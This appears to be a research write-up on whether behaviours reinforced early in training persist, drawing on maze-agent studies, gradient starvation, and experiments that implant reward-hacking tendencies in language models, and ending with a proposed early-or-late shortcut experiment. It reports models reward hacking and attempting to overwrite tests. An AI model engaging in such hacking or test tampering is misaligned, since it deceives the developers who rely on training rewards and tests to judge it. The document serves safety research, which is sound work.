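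Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. However, its second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so a preference for blue diamonds never reduced its reward. The result shows only that an early preference can last when later training doesn't penalize it.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross, so reversing the stages could change the final preferences. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

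### Blocking and gradient starvation

Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, which they call blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food.

In neural networks, a likely cause is gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early removes the gradient that would have trained others. If an early feature raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 99%, the usual classification loss gives the other features in that example only one-fiftieth as much gradient as before.

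*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrated the effect with a small network that had to separate two groups of points. Shifting the points slightly made horizontal position enough to tell the groups apart, and the network then ignored vertical position. Longer training, several standard forms of regularization and a switch to the Adam optimizer did not change this. The paper also proved, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other. Penalizing large outputs, which limits the network's confidence, allowed the network to learn both features.

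*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier paper that coined the term, linked starvation to frequency, with the most frequent features starving the least frequent ones. Suppose one feature appears in every example and another in 1% of them, and both always indicate the right answer. If both weights start at zero and follow the average gradient for 10,000 units of time, the common feature's weight reaches about 9.2 and the rare one's about 0.09. Without the common feature, the rare one's weight would have reached 4.6, about 50 times as much.

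Policy-gradient training can starve features of gradient in the same way, since advantages approach zero once the model succeeds at nearly every attempt. If researchers make a hack common early in training, it could therefore train one feature and leave little gradient for the features it would have trained had it been rare. This requires the early feature to work on most of the same tasks, because the model still has something to learn on tasks where that feature fails.

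### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes in the tests. It then simulates how policy-gradient training would change those numbers.

Let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for each it lacks, and let w be the ten numbers. A matrix S describes how readily the agent learns each feature and which features it confuses. The value of the object is v = φ · Sw, and the agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The simulated training increases p, with a bonus of strength τ for remaining uncertain. Each step changes w in proportion to

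(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the push from the two-action case with a reward difference of 1. The first factor reaches zero when v is 1/τ, and learning then stops. A stage that continues to this point has the total effect

w(after) = w(before) + (1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|² · Sᵀφ,

where v is the goal's value at the start of the stage. Training adds only the value that the goal still lacks and divides it among the goal's features. If an earlier stage has already made one of those features valuable, the others gain less.

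The table below shows this for the simplest case, in which the agent learns all features equally easily and never confuses them. All values start at zero, and 1/τ is 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

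If the agent trains on the red diamond first, it learns half as much about crosses, and reversing the two stages swaps the values of the shapes. The order makes no difference for the blue diamond and the red cross, which share neither color nor shape.

The same equation implies that order leaves a permanent difference in the table only because training never returns to the first goal. If training keeps alternating between the red diamond and the red cross, red eventually reaches a value of 2/3 and each shape 1/3, whichever goal came first. Reinforcement learning on language models usually mixes many tasks throughout, which should weaken this kind of order effect.

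Order also explained little of the variation between agents. The average prediction error was 0.151 for the full method, 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages, 0.204 for one that ignored everything before the last stage, and 0.368 for random guessing. Ignoring the first stage increased the error about 25 times as much as ignoring the order. One reason is that only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis had goals that shared exactly one feature, the case in which order should matter. Brown and Young add that their method may not fully capture order effects.

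The maze results show that policy-gradient training can leave lasting preferences that depend on the order of training, and they suggest a mechanism. We can't infer from them how large such effects are in language models, which start reinforcement learning with a vast number of features from pretraining. The study used one kind of network and one random seed for each training sequence. Its stages also rewarded different goals, whereas an amplified run and an ordinary run usually have the same reward and differ only in how often the model earns it in a particular way.

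### Tendencies implanted before reinforcement learning

In several experiments, researchers have given language models a tendency before their main post-training and checked whether it survived. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. In a Haiku base model, this raised the rate of hacking on test tasks from 4.1% to 7.2%. Documents that described Claude as never hacking lowered it to 2.9%.

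Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, including a small increase in attempts to overwrite tests. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some were too small to distinguish from chance. The remaining effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs, which still reflect the implanted tendency, while supervised training uses outputs from elsewhere.

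A tendency can also persist without being visible. In one experiment, supervised training left all the models with very little reward-seeking. The models then trained in a toy reinforcement-learning environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but reward-seeking became much more common in the models that had earlier trained on the documents about Claude hacking. A test before the reinforcement learning would have missed most of this difference. The results are preliminary, and the models had trained on about 150 million tokens of these documents, far more training data than would normally encourage such a tendency.

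OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less persistent effect from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and a second copy on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

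The three models still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the two midtrained models scored about the same on most tests, but the model trained on bad behavior did better on one. The three models' average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly. OpenAI tested only one type of document, so the effects of other material might last longer.

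An early tendency can have the opposite effect later. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), whose *Alignment Pretraining* was the source of OpenAI's documents, added text about aligned AI to a model's pretraining data. After post-training, the model showed 9% misalignment, compared with 34% for a model trained on unfiltered text. But a model given text about misaligned AI instead also ended up less misaligned than the baselines. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in post-training.

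A tendency's survival may depend on whether later training favors changing it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

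Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter reduced this to 13%. The model could still describe the charter, and its stated preference was for following rules over making a profit. The 164 replacements were the only examples in the fine-tuning data that distinguished between the two rules, which may explain their large effect. This resembles the maze result, where early preferences lasted when nothing in the second stage tested them.

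Baines and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a model from Google's Gemma 4 family. Midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that effects lasted better through reinforcement learning. But Baines and colleagues' supervised examples drew on the implanted rule, while Hu and colleagues' taught ordinary assistant behavior. Most conditions in the charter experiments also had only one seed.

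The order of supervised training can matter even when the data are identical. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior, which damaged its performance on science questions. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions from the start preserved both the performance and the target behavior, but training on them afterward restored the performance and eroded the behavior. Misalignment from insecure code likewise faded when ordinary chat came afterward but not when it was mixed in. In both cases, the most recent training had the most influence, so training first gave a behavior no lasting advantage.

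### Long supervised training before reinforcement learning

Earlier training can also affect what reinforcement learning is able to find. In an ICML workshop paper, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained two coding models for different lengths of time to imitate solutions to 5,000 problems. They then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps, using three random seeds. The table shows average results for the imitation training lengths they tested in both models.

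| Passes through the supervised data | Qwen 3B before RL, solved in one attempt | Qwen 3B peak during RL, solved within ten attempts | DeepSeek 6.7B peak during RL, solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 89.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 88.8% |

More supervised training made Qwen slightly better before reinforcement learning but much worse during it. DeepSeek showed no such decline.

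Aphale and Liu attribute the decline to a loss of variety. Longer imitation made Qwen's outputs more alike, which left GRPO fewer groups with mixed results to learn from. With eight outputs per group, at least half of the groups provide no signal once the success rate drops below 8.3%. In one run of the most heavily trained version, the success rate fell to 2% by step 200, where about 85% of groups would provide no signal. DeepSeek started at 35% or more and stayed well above 8.3%.

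This is a better explanation of why Qwen had trouble recovering than of why it declined. Its success rate before reinforcement learning was well above the threshold, and an absence of gradient can't by itself make a model worse. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation after training, which used more samples, the least heavily trained version of Qwen solved 60% of problems within ten attempts and the most heavily trained solved 55%, a much smaller gap than at their peaks.

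The result suggests that long training on demonstrations poses a risk for amplification. A model that imitates one kind of hack over many passes through the demonstrations may stop trying alternatives. The early training would then have a lasting effect by limiting exploration, even if it didn't create a lasting motive.

### Changes inside the model

If reinforcement learning rebuilt a model's internal features, an early change in them might shape the rest of training. Two studies from 2026 measured these changes with sparse autoencoders and a related tool. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, and people can interpret many of these features.

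In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. During 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was nearly five times as great in a late layer as in an early one. By the end, about 28% of the set of active features had been replaced.

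About 86% of the strengthening was complete by step 50. It mainly affected features for formatting, such as the breaks between steps. Artificially strengthening these features in the original model raised its score from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning, but mostly because the model put more answers in the required format. Reasoning improved more slowly, over 2,000 further steps.

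Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same models on the same data, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning. They compared the copies using sparse crosscoders, which describe two or more models with a shared set of features. Imitation quickly produced many specialized features, which then persisted. Reinforcement learning produced fewer, and the 50 most distinctive ones kept changing between checkpoints until late in training.

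The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about when reinforcement learning has its effect. Du and colleagues measured how strongly features were active, while Shi and colleagues ranked features by how specific they were to the trained model. Such a ranking can change a lot when all the differences are small. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that these may learn different features, so the method could have caused some of the turnover.

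Small, gradual changes could mean that reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing features, in which case later training might easily reverse an early advantage. They could also mean that the model is slowly learning new features, which could last. Even a small internal change can have a large effect on behavior, as the formatting result shows. Neither study varied the order of training, so we can't tell from them whether an early change would persist.

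### An early-or-late test

A direct test would reinforce the block of 400 shortcut episodes from the matched-count experiment at the start of half the runs and after 20,000 ordinary episodes in the rest. Using recorded episodes with a fixed advantage would keep the reinforced text identical. Because recorded episodes aren't on-policy for every model, a second version should sample new ones from the same tasks.

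All runs would then continue on tasks where the shortcut and the intended solution earn the same reward. This final phase should last for some time after rewards level off. Otherwise, the late block could have a larger effect simply because it was more recent. The learning rate should stay constant, since Du and colleagues found that a declining learning rate had caused an apparent plateau in their training, and the model improved again when they raised it. The runs should also omit a KL penalty, which could erase the difference under study.

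The main result would be the difference in shortcut use between the two orders, compared with the spread between seeds within each order. Suppose the final rates averaged 60% with the early block and 40% with the late one. The order would clearly have mattered if seeds typically differed by 5 points, but a handful of runs couldn't rule out chance if they differed by 30. A wide spread between seeds would also mean that small random differences during training have lasting effects, even if the timing of the block doesn't. Measuring the rates throughout the final phase would show whether the gap between orders was still shrinking when training stopped.

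Even if the models ended with equal rates, early training could still have had a lasting effect, because the models may differ in a hidden tendency like the one Hu and colleagues found. To test this, researchers could add a last round of training in which the shortcut earns more reward than the intended solution, and count how many episodes each model needs to adopt it. If models with the early block adopted the shortcut sooner than models with the late block that started the round at the same rate, early reinforcement would have had a lasting effect that wasn't visible in the rate.
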